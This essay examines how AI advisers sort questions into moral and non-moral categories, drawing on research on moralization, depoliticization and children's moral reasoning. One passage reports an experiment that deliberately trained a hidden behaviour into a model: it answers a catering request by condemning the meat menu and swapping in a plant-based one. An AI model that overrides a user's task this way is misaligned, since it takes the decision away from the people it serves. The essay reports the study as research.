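# How AI Advisers Sort Questions into Moral and Non-Moral, and What Follows

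## What it means to treat a question as a moral one

An adviser is a person or an AI system that people ask what to do or think. Any answer an adviser gives treats the question as a particular kind of question, such as one about cost, taste, health, technical knowledge, or right and wrong. Advisers usually do this sorting, or categorization, without saying so. Psychologists have spent about three decades studying how things people once regarded as mere preferences become moral issues for them. Assistants, the chat systems built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it), are a new case for this research because a handful of them now answer everyday questions for a very large number of people.

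### One request, four kinds of answer

Suppose a school writes to an assistant: plan a week of canteen lunches with meat, as cheaply as possible.

If the assistant treats the school's request as a question of cost, it compares prices per portion, prefers chicken thighs to breasts, and stretches the minced beef in the bolognese with lentils. If it treats the request as a question of taste, it considers what the children will actually eat, and it can still add the lentils because ten-year-olds may not notice them under enough tomato. If it treats the request as a question of nutrition, it considers iron, salt and fibre, and adds the lentils for the fibre. If it treats the request as an ethical question, it may well recommend lentils too, but it also considers parties the school never mentioned: the chickens, whose low price may reflect how a farm kept them, and perhaps the poorer pupils for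 whom this is the main meal of the day.

So all four answers could lead to the same menu, but they give the school different reasons for it. If lentils double in price, a school with only the cost answer drops them. A school with the nutritional answer looks for fibre somewhere else, and a school with the ethical answer can't decide on price alone.

An ethical concern can also enter such a task as a number. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) scored menus for a hypothetical restaurant on how likely people were to visit and how much animal use was involved. An adviser working to those two scores might considerably reduce the meat served in the school canteen without the school ever considering animal use as a moral question.

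### Category and verdict

The category is the kind of question an adviser takes itself to be answering, and the verdict is the answer it gives. An adviser can stay neutral about the verdict and still settle the category. For example, an assistant that lists the prices of chicken and pork without recommending either has still treated the choice as a question of price. An assistant can also treat the choice as a moral question without opposing meat. It could raise the treatment of the chickens and conclude that a cheap hot meal with meat in it is justified for children who would otherwise eat badly, or it could raise the issue and leave the conclusion to the school.

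*Moralization* (Zhang, 2025), a review of the psychological literature, makes nearly the same distinction. For example, moralization brings smoking into the moral domain, and moral judgment comes afterwards, when someone evaluates a particular person smoking in public. Zhang also adopts the two-stage model in *The what, how, and why of moralization* (Rhee, Schein and Bastian, 2019), in which people first determine whether something is a moral issue at all (moral recognition) and then how strongly they judge it (moral amplification). The way an adviser categorizes a question mainly concerns recognition.

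Much of the research on moral judgment in AI systems concerns the verdicts models reach. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models changed whom they blamed when a dilemma was told from a different point of view, or when they gave their verdict and explanation in a different order, even though the moral evidence stayed the same. But those dilemmas were already presented as moral ones. A model that assigns blame consistently could still miss a moral issue in an everyday request, such as a catering order.

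*Assert, don't describe* (2026) deliberately keeps the category, moral or non-moral, nearly fixed within each test item. Each item offers two possible answers to a question about animals. Both acknowledge the animals' welfare in largely the same vocabulary, but one reaches a pro-animal conclusion and the other accepts a trade-off, defers to the status quo or leaves the matter to individual choice. Answers that leave it to individual choice are harder to classify. "That's up to you" sounds like a verdict, but it can also move the question into what developmental psychologists call the personal domain, meaning the individual's own business. They distinguish this from moral matters (wrong whatever the rules say) and conventional ones (wrong only because of a rule).

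An adviser can also treat a question as moral and impose its own answer in the same reply. In one experiment, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trained a model to do this when asked for help catering a fifty-person anniversary party with a butcher's order and a carving station. The model learned to reply that the menu was "built entirely on the backs of animals" and to replace it with a plant-based one. Because this behaviour was trained in deliberately, it is not evidence of what ordinary assistants do, but the experiment's scoring rule is useful because it separates offering an optional alternative from redirecting the task. In the canteen case, an adviser could raise the moral question by noting what higher-welfare chicken would add to the bill and still leave the choice of menu to the school, whereas supplying an unrequested vegan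 menu would take that choice away.

An adviser can notice a moral problem without saying what should happen. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared four assistants' advice with the advice that users of a Reddit relationship forum had endorsed, across 11,565 posts. The models identified many of the same dynamics as the human commenters. Yet on posts about abuse or safety threats where the forum strongly agreed, they recommended leaving at roughly half the human rate. They also hedged more, giving qualifications in place of a position, and used more therapeutic language. The forum isn't a neutral standard, since its users may be too quick to tell strangers to leave. Still, describing a problem in therapeutic language is a way of categorizing it, and a model can do this even when it has correctly recognized harm.

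### Preferences that become values

*Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) gives the usual definition of moralization, the process by which morally neutral objects or activities acquire moral qualities, for one person or for a whole culture. In the paper's terms, a preference becomes a value. Someone who likes eggplant and dislikes olives has a preference, and is unlikely to think much about how to defend it. Values last longer and are more central to a person's sense of self, and violations of them tend to provoke anger, contempt, guilt, shame or disgust. One of the paper's American examples is changing attitudes to slavery. Its clearest contemporary example is smoking, which went from a personal preference to an immoral activity, partly because of the argument that smoke harms bystanders.

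The idea matters because of its consequences, which Rozin set out again in *The Process of Moralization* (1999). Governments and institutions pay more attention to a moralized activity, and scientific research that supports the moral position is encouraged. People feel entitled to censure others. Parents pass the attitude on to their children more effectively than they would a taste. Individuals look for more reasons to believe what they already do, and in at least some cases they come to feel disgust. For example, a head teacher can change the school canteen's meat supplier with a phone call while parents see meat as a matter of preference, but once enough of them see it as a moral matter, the change may lead to letters, a petition and perhaps a council policy.

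Rozin and colleagues tested part of this on people who avoid meat. In 1987 they recruited volunteers through notices around the University of Pennsylvania and in a nearby natural-food store, and analysed 103 questionnaires. Respondents rated twenty reasons for avoiding meat and marked which had come first. Thirty-six had started for moral or ecological reasons but not for health, and twenty-six for health but neither of the other reasons. The table gives the main comparisons between these two groups.

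| Measure | Moral origin | Health origin |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with all twenty reasons (maximum 100) | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| Agreement with the nine reasons classed as neither moral, ecological nor health | 28.5 | 24.9 |
| Disgust at meat (composite score) | 9.9 | 6.9 |
| Range of animal foods rejected (9 to 27) | 23.8 | 19.9 |
| Liking for meat's taste, smell, texture and look | 13.4 | 15.5 (no significant difference) |

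The researchers had expected moral vegetarians to find meat less pleasant to the senses, but the last row shows no reliable difference. So a pupil who comes to think eating sausages is wrong may still like them.

The study's sample was small and not random, as the researchers acknowledged. It also measured participants only once, and they had chosen their own reasons, so it can't show that starting from a moral reason caused the disgust. For vegetarians, the claim about parents and children was a prediction, since the researchers knew of no relevant data.

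Leong, Chan and colleagues, in *On the moralization of vegetarianism and differences between health and moral vegetarians*, recalculated the group comparisons while planning a replication with 830 participants. The differences in reasons and disgust held up, but the difference in the range of foods did not. Its t statistic (the gap between the groups relative to the noise) fell from the published 4.51 to 1.99, at the edge of significance. That correction may rest on a misprint. The 1997 table gives the moral group's scores a standard deviation of 9.6, but scores on a scale from 9 to 27 with a mean of 23.8 cannot have a standard deviation much above 7. A value of about 3.5 would roughly restore the original result.

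A harder problem is who decides which reasons are moral. In *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism*, Nuijten (2025) recommended the replication plan before any data existed and published the reviews with her decision. One reviewer, Ben De Groeve, pointed out that the 1997 questionnaire lists "killing and eating animals makes it easier for us to be aggressive and violent" as a personal reason, though many people would call it a moral one. The nine supposedly non-moral reasons include three of this kind and two about disgust. So the finding that moral vegetarians gather extra non-moral reasons partly repeats the disgust finding and partly results from how the researchers categorized the reasons. This objection applies less to the disgust finding itself.

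*Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) treats moralization as a continuum rather than a category that an issue is either in or out of. Moral emotions push a person along it, and so does moral piggybacking (a term from Rozin), which means connecting a new issue to a principle one already holds, as when someone who believes killing is wrong first applies that belief to eating meat. Enjoyment, conformity and rationalization push the other way. If this is right, one remark from an adviser about chickens would rarely turn a non-moral question into a moral one for the school cook. It might slightly change how much moral weight the cook gives the question, and further remarks might change it again.

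### Losing moral weight, and leaving politics

An issue can also lose its moral weight. Rozin and colleagues call this amoralization, the process by which values become preferences, and in 1997 they saw it happening in American attitudes to divorce and marijuana. Amoralization need not lead to approval, since a person may no longer think a friend's divorce is wrong but still think it unwise or sad.

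Depoliticization means moving a question out of public contest, such as by presenting it as technical or inevitable. It can happen without amoralization. If a council hands its canteens to a contractor at a fixed price per meal, councillors may stop debating meat even though many parents still think serving it is wrong. A question can also be politically contested without being widely seen as moral, as when parties fight for years over a tax threshold that hardly anyone treats as a matter of conscience.

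### From one answer to a public debate

The worry about advisers is that their sorting could decide which questions a society argues about morally. For that to be true, four things have to happen:

1. Assignment: the adviser puts the question in a category, openly or through what the answer includes and omits. The assistant costs the menu and leaves out the chickens.
2. Adoption: the asker takes up that category. The cook comes to see the menu as a budgeting problem.
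3. Reasoning: the category changes how the asker reasons, including which considerations count, what the asker will trade for what, and how the asker regards people who disagree.
4. Spread: across many askers, the issue enters moral debate or stays out of it. Parents' evenings argue about meat, or they don't.

Audits of advisers' output can help show how they assign questions to the moral or non-moral category. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) describes MANTA, a test that hides animal-welfare stakes inside ordinary requests and scores whether a language model raises them unprompted. MANTA then applies three rounds of pressure to see whether the model keeps its stated position, which tests its verdict. Tests of this sort examine text, and as the paper points out, they do not measure whether a model acts on the concern once it has tools. An assistant with access to the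 school's wholesale account could assign a category just by placing the order.

Showing that an AI adviser treats a question as moral doesn't show that users adopt that view. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) studies the value preferences of language models on 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums. It starts from the premise that the values in a model's advice may influence how users see their choices. The premise is plausible, but measuring the models' values doesn't test it.

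To test whether people adopt an adviser's category, researchers would need to give similar people advice that differs in category, and later ask them, without prompting, what the question is about. They need the comparison because askers usually arrive with a category of their own. The school, for example, asked for something cheap, so an assistant that answers on price may have changed nothing. How long the effect lasts also matters, and *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) examines whether a model's influence on people's moral inclinations lasts for weeks and reaches real decisions. But a shift in how people judge a dilemma they already regard as moral is closer to a change of verdict than a change of category, so even a lasting one would not settle the canteen case. Feinberg and colleagues suggest that heavy-handed moral arguments may also backfire by making people insist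 more firmly that an issue has no moral bearing, much as warnings about smoking have left some smokers less inclined to quit.

To study how treating a question as moral affects reasoning, researchers can compare people who hold the same position but categorize it differently, as the vegetarian study did. A better method is to assign the category at random and measure what people will then trade, pay or concede. Survey researchers also ask people directly how far an attitude rests on their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. Feinberg and colleagues followed people over time, which can show moralization as it happens. One of their studies spanned a semester-long university course that highlighted the suffering of animals raised for meat. But a semester-long course is a much stronger intervention than one line in a menu plan, so an effect of the course would be little evidence about the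 effect of the line.

Spread is the hardest to study because experiments on individual askers can't measure it. The evidence has to come from histories and from surveys repeated over many years, in which advisers are one influence among several. The moral standing of smoking, for example, changed amid public-health statistics, the dispute over passive smoking, and restrictions by governments and employers, so it would be difficult to say how much of the change came from doctors' advice. Assistants could differ from earlier advisers in how widely they repeat an omission. A dietitian who never mentions animal welfare affects a few kitchens, and other dietitians do mention it, but if one widely used assistant never mentions it, every school that asks that assistant gets advice with the same omission.

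## Theories of how political questions become technical ones

Long before computers gave advice, political theorists worried that a question could drop out of public debate without anyone deciding that it should. They mostly blamed officials, economists and engineers, but disagreed about what a society loses when a political question becomes a technical one.

### Hidden conflict and missing discussion

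The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party in 1933, gave an early version of the argument in an October 1929 lecture in Barcelona, *Das Zeitalter der Neutralisierungen und Entpolitisierungen* ("The Age of Neutralizations and Depoliticizations"), which he reprinted in the 1932 edition of *The Concept of the Political*. Schmitt claimed that Europe's leading thinkers had focused on a different central subject in each century: theology in the sixteenth, metaphysics in the seventeenth, morality in the eighteenth and economics in the nineteenth. He argued that the central subject affects what people see as a problem and what they accept as a solution. The Lisbon earthquake of 1755 set off a flood of moralizing literature, but Schmitt thought that by 1929 a similar earthquake would pass almost unnoticed, while a currency crash would alarm everyone. In a moral age, every problem looks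 like one of education. In an economic age, people expect better production and distribution to make moral questions superfluous.

In Schmitt's account, each of these shifts began as an escape from conflict. After the religious wars, Europeans looked for a neutral subject on which they could agree, found new things to fight about there, and had to look for another. Technology seemed to end the search, since a radio carries anyone's news and the post delivers anyone's parcels. Schmitt replied that technology can serve freedom or oppression, and that somebody still has to decide which, because nobody can derive the answer from technical principles. When the decision is treated as technical, people can no longer see clearly who is making it, and against whom. Elsewhere in the book he warned that people who rule by economic means and call this non-political escape "political responsibility and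 visibility".

One can accept that warning without accepting Schmitt's idea of politics, which he defined by the distinction between friend and enemy, with war as the extreme case. His history is also very sweeping, but it contains a prediction that if people move a question to neutral ground, they will eventually start fighting about it there.

In "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968), Jürgen Habermas replied to his fellow philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who thought that modern technology itself embodied domination and that a free society would need a new kind of science. Habermas objected to technical reasoning only when it was applied to questions that were not technical.

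Habermas starts by distinguishing work from interaction. Work means choosing effective means to a given end, and someone who breaks a technical rule fails to reach it. Interaction means living with others under norms that all of them recognize, and they reproach anyone who breaks one. Technical questions are about how to reach an end. Practical questions, as Habermas uses the term, are about which ends and norms people should live by, and only discussion among those people can properly settle them. How to feed four hundred pupils on a small, fixed budget is a technical question, but whether the budget should be that small is a practical one.

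Habermas then explains why governments came to prefer technical questions. Defenders of nineteenth-century capitalism could justify it by the fairness of free exchange. Once states began steering the economy to prevent crises, that justification failed, because citizens could see that who got what depended partly on political decisions. Governments offered growth, welfare and secure jobs instead. Politics became largely a matter of preventing breakdowns, which experts could do without public discussion. Discussion might even get in their way by reopening the question of what the system was for. Science and technology made this arrangement look unavoidable, because social development seemed to follow from technical progress.

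Habermas thinks the loss goes beyond a poor decision, because people stop noticing that political and technical questions differ and so don't miss the discussion. But his distinction treats the tools themselves as fairly neutral. Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, argues for a critical theory of technology "beyond instrumentalism", the view that technology is only a neutral means. This matters for AI assistants because software that ranks a school's menus by price unless told otherwise already has a goal built in, one the school may never have chosen.

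### A livestock project in Lesotho

The anthropologist James Ferguson closely followed one issue as it changed from a political question into a technical one, which neither essay does. *The anti-politics machine* (Ferguson, 1994; first published in 1990) examines the Thaba-Tseka project, a Canadian-funded project in Lesotho, a small mountainous country surrounded by South Africa. The project began in 1975 as a livestock and grazing scheme and by about 1980 had grown to cover roads, services, farming and local government, according to *The Ironies of Development*, a review of the book (Freund, 1990).

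Most able-bodied men in Lesotho worked across the border, many of them in South African mines. The anthropologist Colin Murray cited a survey in which migrants' earnings supplied about 70 per cent of average rural household income, and crops about 6 per cent. Yet the planners described Lesotho as a country of peasants who knew little about markets and needed roads and better farming methods. A livestock project can do very little about South African wages and labour laws, but it can do something about bad farming, which was the problem the planners identified.

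The results were poor. Planners had hoped to send farm products out on the new roads, which instead mostly brought in cheaper consumer goods. Men kept cattle for security and prestige and sold them mainly when forced to by poverty, so easier access to markets changed little. In extracts from Ferguson's book in Thought Provokers' blog post *Practicing "Development" (Ferguson, 1990)*, stock owners objected that improved breeds would die in the mountains and would need fodder, which they could grow only by giving up food crops. Officials almost always recorded these objections as a lack of understanding.

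They missed the party politics too. The project recruited hundreds of labourers through village committees that the ruling party controlled. When Ferguson asked the project's coordinator about this in 1983, the coordinator seemed never to have heard of the connection. He said the government had told him to hire through the committees, and added, "We can't afford to get involved with politics."

Ferguson told Gilman and Ticktin in a 2013 interview that Lesotho was full of failed development projects and that he wanted to know what they did, having lost interest in why they failed. He concluded that they extended the state's bureaucracy into the countryside while presenting poverty and powerlessness as technical problems. Freund accepts that the government used the Thaba-Tseka project to establish a new administrative district, but calls the general thesis about state expansion "somewhat unproven".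 We can't conclude from one project in one country that development work regularly has this effect.

The case also shows a limit to depoliticization. In 1979 the project fenced 1,500 hectares for a graziers' association, and an evaluation for the Canadian aid agency praised it as an outstanding achievement. By the end of the next year local people had cut or knocked down much of the fence and stolen the gates, and the manager's office had burned down. The planners classed grazing as a technical question, which determined what went into appraisals and budgets and therefore where the money went, but the villagers never accepted that classification.

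### Why officials turn to numbers

Ferguson's planners had a technical remedy and described a problem to suit it. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian of science Theodore Porter gives another reason for technical descriptions. He argues that officials rely on strict numerical rules mainly when they are weak. Officials under suspicion can't simply appeal to their own judgment, as a trusted expert can. They need to show that the result didn't depend on them, and a fixed procedure lets them make decisions while appearing only to follow the rules.

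His main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of flood-control projects to exceed their costs. Railways, electricity companies and rival agencies attacked the Corps's figures, and under that pressure government engineers and economists made the rules of cost-benefit analysis increasingly uniform. The method can even put a price on lives saved. French state engineers also calculated, but as members of a secure elite they kept much more discretion.

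An assistant advises strangers, many of whom suspect it of political bias, so its makers may have a similar reason to prefer answers that look impersonal. For example, a price per portion of chicken is easier to defend than a view about how chickens should live. This is only an analogy, and companies' written rules on neutrality would be better evidence.

Numbers can also open a question to argument. The Corps's opponents could attack its sums because they were on paper, whereas an engineer's private judgment is harder to attack. But any adviser has to leave things out. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares language models with markets and bureaucracies, which all reduce a complicated world to summaries that people can act on. Such summaries let millions of people cooperate, but they can seem monstrous to the people they harm. Omitting something therefore isn't much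 of a fault in a costed menu unless the people who care about the omission can't see it or challenge it.

### Where a question can go

Two British typologies describe these moves more exactly. In *Why We Hate Politics* (2007), Colin Hay defines politics as the capacity for agency and deliberation in situations of genuine collective choice. He sorts issues into four areas. In the governmental sphere, ministers and legislators decide them. In the public sphere, people debate them or public bodies handle them, but politicians don't directly answer for them. In the private sphere, individuals and households deal with them. In the realm of necessity, people regard them as fate or nature, so they see nothing to decide. An issue becomes more political as it moves from necessity towards government, and less political as it moves back.

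"Rethinking depoliticisation: beyond the governmental" (Matthew Wood and Matthew Flinders, 2014) names three forms of depoliticization that correspond to Hay's three steps away from government. The table applies them to a council that asks an assistant whether its schools should keep serving cheap chicken.

| Hay's step | Wood and Flinders's form | What happens | The assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
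| Government to public sphere | Governmental | Politicians hand the decision to an agency, a court or a fixed rule | Let an independent nutrition board decide |
| Public to private sphere | Societal | A shared problem becomes a matter for individuals | Let each family choose whether its child eats meat |
| Private sphere to necessity | Discursive | People talk as if no choice exists | At current prices nothing else is realistic |

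The assistant can't carry out the governmental form by itself, because a council has to hand over the decision. The societal form also needs some cooperation, since families can't choose unless the canteen offers two meals. But the discursive form only requires the council to believe what the assistant says, so it is the easiest form for a chat answer to accomplish. The council can at least check such an answer by finding out what lentils cost.

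None of these labels shows that a move is wrong. Leaving lunch to each family may be right if what a child eats is the family's own business, and sometimes there is no alternative. The moves can also conflict. When a government gives control of interest rates to an independent central bank, ministers become less accountable for the rates, but people may argue about the bank more than they argued about the minister. An assistant can also move a question towards government, by telling a cook who thinks the budget can't be changed that councillors vote on it every year.

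### Companies that avoid moral language

Companies can stop treating an issue as a moral one without persuading anyone that it is morally neutral. Andrew Crane, a scholar of business ethics, described this in "Corporate Greening as Amoralization" (2000). In his interviews and case studies, people tended to present green measures as good business, in terms of costs, customers and reputation, although many writers had expected environmental policies to make companies more moral. Rozin and colleagues use "amoralization" differently, to mean a value turning into a preference. A manager who defends a recycling scheme on grounds of cost may still care about it morally but think the finance director won't.

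An assistant helping that manager write a proposal could reasonably do the same. The risk is that the scheme stops saving money, as the canteen's did when lentils doubled in price, and the only written argument for it no longer holds.

However, adding moral language doesn't necessarily change what companies do. In *Change in Rhetoric but not in Action?*, Gutierrez-Huerter O, Gold and Trautrims (2021) followed how businesses, politicians, unions and campaigners in British construction talked about modern slavery, an umbrella term for severe labour exploitation, from 2014 to 2019. They found five ways of framing it, one of which presented slavery first as a management issue and later as a matter of human moral obligation. Yet no common pattern of action followed. They attribute this partly to early, rigid framings that gave businesses no moral responsibility, and to the lack of business support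 for a later framing centred on decent work.

### When moral language closes a question

Some theorists think moralizing a political question can shut down political debate as effectively as treating it as technical. Schmitt had already described moral and economic language as two ways of avoiding political words. In *The Concept of the Political*, he complained that the Treaty of Versailles combined a moral judgment about responsibility for the war with an economic demand for reparations, and avoided terms such as annexation. He wrote that in the new vocabulary of peacekeeping, an opponent was no longer an enemy but "an outlaw of humanity". As a German nationalist, he had an obvious interest in making this complaint.

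The political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who edited the essay collection *The Challenge of Carl Schmitt* (1999), adopted Schmitt's point but not his hostility to liberal democracy. In *On the Political* (2005), she argues that parties have come to present their conflicts as right against wrong rather than left against right. She thinks democracy needs adversaries, people who fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so. In her view, people who define their opponents as evil won't debate them and can only try to defeat them or shut them out. One of her examples is from 2000, when other European governments imposed diplomatic sanctions on Austria after the far-right Freedom Party joined its government. Mouffe thought the moral condemnation spared them from asking why so many Austrians had voted for the party.

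Wendy Brown, an American political theorist, makes a related argument in the chapter "Moralism as Anti-Politics" of *Politics Out of History* (2001). She distinguishes morality from moralism, a habit of reproach that she thinks grows when people lose confidence that they can change anything. An activist who concentrates on someone's offensive remark can end up treating an injustice with economic and historical causes as the speaker's fault. An assistant would do something similar if it told a school cook that buying cheap chicken was cruel without mentioning that the council had set the budget.

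Mouffe and Brown argue from examples, but there are counterexamples, such as the abolitionists, who used moral condemnation to turn slavery from a trade into a public issue. Moralizing can apparently bring a question into politics and then make it harder to settle there. Surveys and experiments are needed to show whether it regularly makes questions harder to settle.

People with strong moral views don't always use moral language either. Hill (2023), in *Russian Orthodox framing of abortion in online journalism on religion*, analysed 150 newspaper articles that quoted or were written by clergy and others serving in the Russian Orthodox Church, which teaches that abortion is a grave sin. Practical arguments, such as those about population decline and health, were dominant in 94 articles and religious arguments in 68, with some articles counted under both. Only about 3 per cent of Russians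 are practising Orthodox Christians by one strict definition, so warnings about sin would leave most readers unmoved. The practical arguments helped keep abortion in public dispute. An assistant that treats them as purely demographic would miss the moral dispute behind them.

A question can also leave public debate while remaining moral, if people hand it to ethics specialists. *Ethicisation and Reliance on Ethics Expertise* (Hedlund, 2023) defines ethicisation as the tendency to frame problems as ethical, possibly at the expense of their economic, legal or political aspects. For example, the European Union resolved its dispute over patents on biological material only after calling in ethics experts in the late twentieth century.

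Hedlund identifies two opposite failures in how policymakers use ethical advice. In under-reliance, they ask for advice and ignore it, using it only as an alibi. In over-reliance, they assume the ethicists have covered everything, and questions such as who profits from a patent may never come up. She also distinguishes ethics expertise, the ability to clarify positions and their implications, from moral expertise, which would mean knowing which position is right. Following the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, she notes that even if there are moral truths, people who disagree about morality will also disagree about who the moral experts are. An assistant that sets out three views on meat for a council claims only ethics expertise, but its choice of views already narrows the discussion.

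### When delegation works

In "Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility" (1996), Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, made a serious case for taking some decisions away from politicians. Elected politicians have short terms and good reasons to break promises. A government that promises low inflation, for example, may be tempted to stimulate the economy just before an election, and businesses that expect this will raise prices in advance. Handing the decision to an independent body makes the promise believable. Majone limited the argument to policies that aim to make everyone better off. He thought elected politicians should decide redistribution, where one group gains at another's expense. He also thought independent bodies should have clear legal objectives, give reasons for their decisions and answer to courts.

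Alan Blinder, an economist and former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, asked in a 1997 article, "Is Government Too Political?", why Americans accept this arrangement for interest rates and for little else. He observed that monetary policy is technical, that its effects take a long time to appear, and that the pain often comes before the benefit. Much of tax policy has the same features, so he suggested that elected politicians could set the broad aims and an independent authority could design the details. He would still leave politicians the decisions that depend mainly on value judgments.

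This defence works well for a question such as how hot a canteen must keep its chicken. Almost everyone wants to avoid food poisoning, specialists know how to prevent it, and a head teacher short of money might be tempted to skimp on safety. It works less well for central banks than its supporters often suggest, because a decision about how quickly to bring inflation down also affects who loses a job. It fails at Thaba-Tseka, because many stock owners didn't share the aim of selling more cattle and the planners misunderstood how people earned their living.

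This argument does little to justify the canteen assistant's role either. Majone's independent agency has a public mandate that a parliament can revoke, and people can challenge its reasons in court. No parent or councillor voted to let an assistant decide whether animal welfare counts. A school can ignore the assistant's advice, but that limits the harm only if somebody notices what the advice left out.

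### Governments that use AI

Recent critics have applied these ideas to governments that use AI. In *Public policymaking*, an essay for the British anti-poverty charity the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, MacQuillan argues that AI replaces policymaking with "a distorted form of technical action". For instance, a system that predicts which benefit claims are fraudulent sorts claimants without addressing why they are poor. This argument is close to Habermas's, but MacQuillan adds that such systems discount what the people they classify know about their own lives.

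MacQuillan offers no data of his own and relies on well-known scandals, mainly Robodebt in Australia and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Both did great harm, but they only partly support his claim about AI. Robodebt produced false debts largely by averaging people's annual income across the year, which requires no AI. The Dutch tax authority did use a risk-scoring model, but it also applied harsh repayment rules that politicians and officials had chosen. Neither case involved a language model. Both also led to fierce political conflict, with a royal commission in Australia and the resignation of the Dutch government in 2021. This fits Schmitt's prediction that conflict returns to areas treated as neutral, although it came years too late for many of the families.

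In *The silent coup*, a report on Britain for the *New Statesman*, Dunn (2026) says that officials used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for schools, hospitals and housing, and that text from a language model has entered an act of parliament. He describes how ministers came to see AI as a way out of their budget problems. In 2025 the technology secretary spoke of a £45bn "jackpot" for the public sector, though an adviser, Matt Clifford, had already said that real savings would mean painfully rebuilding parts of the state. A savings estimate can easily hide the political question of which parts to rebuild and who would lose by it.

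Most of Dunn's interviewees asked not to be named, so readers can't check much of what they told him, and many had a stake in the struggles they described. His reporting is reasonable evidence that officials use these tools, but much weaker evidence for the "quiet handing over of control" that he says his interviewees described. Cabinet ministers still fought over the Spending Review, and knowing that software analysed the bids isn't enough to establish whether it changed how much money any department received. To find out, someone would have to compare the bids, the software's analysis and the final budgets, and ask which objections ministers never heard because the analysis had left them out.

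## Interview studies of moral, conventional and personal matters

Habermas feared that people were losing the ability to tell one kind of question from another. Psychologists have studied that ability since the 1970s, mostly in children, using an interview that Elliot Turiel devised and Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and others developed. They call their approach social domain theory. If the interview gave clear results for every issue, an adviser could look up which questions are moral.

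### How the interview works

Lawrence Kohlberg, who taught Turiel, and Jean Piaget before him thought that young children understand all rules as orders that adults enforce. Turiel disagreed, and needed a test to identify moral judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, he borrowed two features from philosophers who had tried to define morality. A moral judgment should hold for everyone in similar circumstances, including people in other places and times, and no authority should be able to cancel it.

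The interviewer describes an act, asks whether it is wrong, and then varies the circumstances. Would it still be wrong if the school had no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it? Would it be wrong in another country? The interviewer also asks for a reason. These are the typical answers for three kinds of act:

| Question | Hitting a classmate | Wearing pyjamas to school | Choosing a friend |
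|---|---|---|---|
| Is it wrong? | Yes | Yes | No |
| If no rule forbids it, or the teacher allows it? | Still wrong | Fine | Nobody should make such a rule |
| In another country? | Still wrong | Depends on the custom there | Fine |
| Usual reason | It hurts someone | Rules, custom, good order | It's the child's own business |
| Domain | Moral | Conventional | Personal |

The personal domain is mainly Nucci's contribution. It covers persons, self, identity and internal states, according to *Two Dimensions of Moral Cognition as Correlates of Different Forms of Participation*.

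The first two columns have a lot of support. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than a hundred studies in which preschool children showed signs of genuine moral judgment. Three-year-olds say hitting is wrong even if teachers and parents permit it, but will call a teacher by her first name if she agrees. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* reports that three-year-olds also act on the difference, protesting when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule but not when it opts out of a conventional one. Caravita, Astrologo and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Indices of Neuropsychological Processing Implicated in Moral Domain Reasoning*, found the pattern in older groups too. They asked 24 children, 32 early adolescents and 31 adolescents about breaches that an authority had allowed, and at every age participants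 accepted the moral breaches less than the conventional ones.

Not all studies found that children separate moral from conventional violations. In *No Fair!*, most children said that a teacher's permission would not make moral, conventional or fairness violations okay. Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker reported in a 2002 conference paper that children stopped separating the domains when the conventional offences seemed as serious as the moral ones. Some of the classic difference may therefore come from comparing serious moral offences, such as punching someone, with trivial conventional ones, such as wearing pyjamas in the wrong place.

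### The son who ate chicken

Richard Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller (1987) asked similar questions in India. They used 39 short cases and about 600 interviews to compare orthodox Hindus living around a medieval temple in Bhubaneswar with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood near the University of Chicago. Both groups thought it morally wrong to kick a sleeping dog. Two other cases described an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong with either, but the Indians considered both serious offences, and their answers to the follow-up questions showed that they saw these offences as moral ones. The Indians treated very few offences as merely conventional, and Shweder concluded that Turiel had mistaken a Western boundary for a universal one.

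Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied in the same year that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Hindu participants believed that the son's meal would prevent his father's soul from reaching salvation. They also believed that fish, as a "hot" food, would arouse the widow's sexual appetite, and that giving in to it would offend her dead husband's spirit and cause great suffering. On this view, an Indian and an American can share the principle that one must not harm others and disagree only about what causes harm.

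This is a good reply and probably applies to a lot of everyday disagreement. Two parents who argue about cheap chicken in the school canteen may really disagree about whether the birds suffer, and they can at least look at the evidence together. But the reply doesn't give an adviser a neutral test. An assistant that recognized only scientifically supported harms would class the son's meal as a breach of custom, while his family thinks he has injured his father. The assistant has to decide whose beliefs about harm count before it can use harm to classify a matter as moral or conventional.

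### Offences without victims

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias (1993) tried to remove beliefs about harm from the comparison. They interviewed 360 adults and children of higher and lower social status in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, wealthy Porto Alegre and much poorer Recife, about stories of offences with no obvious victim. In one story, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, and in another, a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. The researchers asked participants whether anyone was hurt instead of assuming that they saw no harm.

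People in Recife were more likely than Philadelphians to treat such acts as moral offences, with Porto Alegre in between. Social status mattered much more than city, and people of lower status moralized more in all three places. The contrast Shweder drew between cultures therefore also exists within an American city, and an assistant that adopted the categories of educated Philadelphians would classify such acts differently from many of their neighbours.

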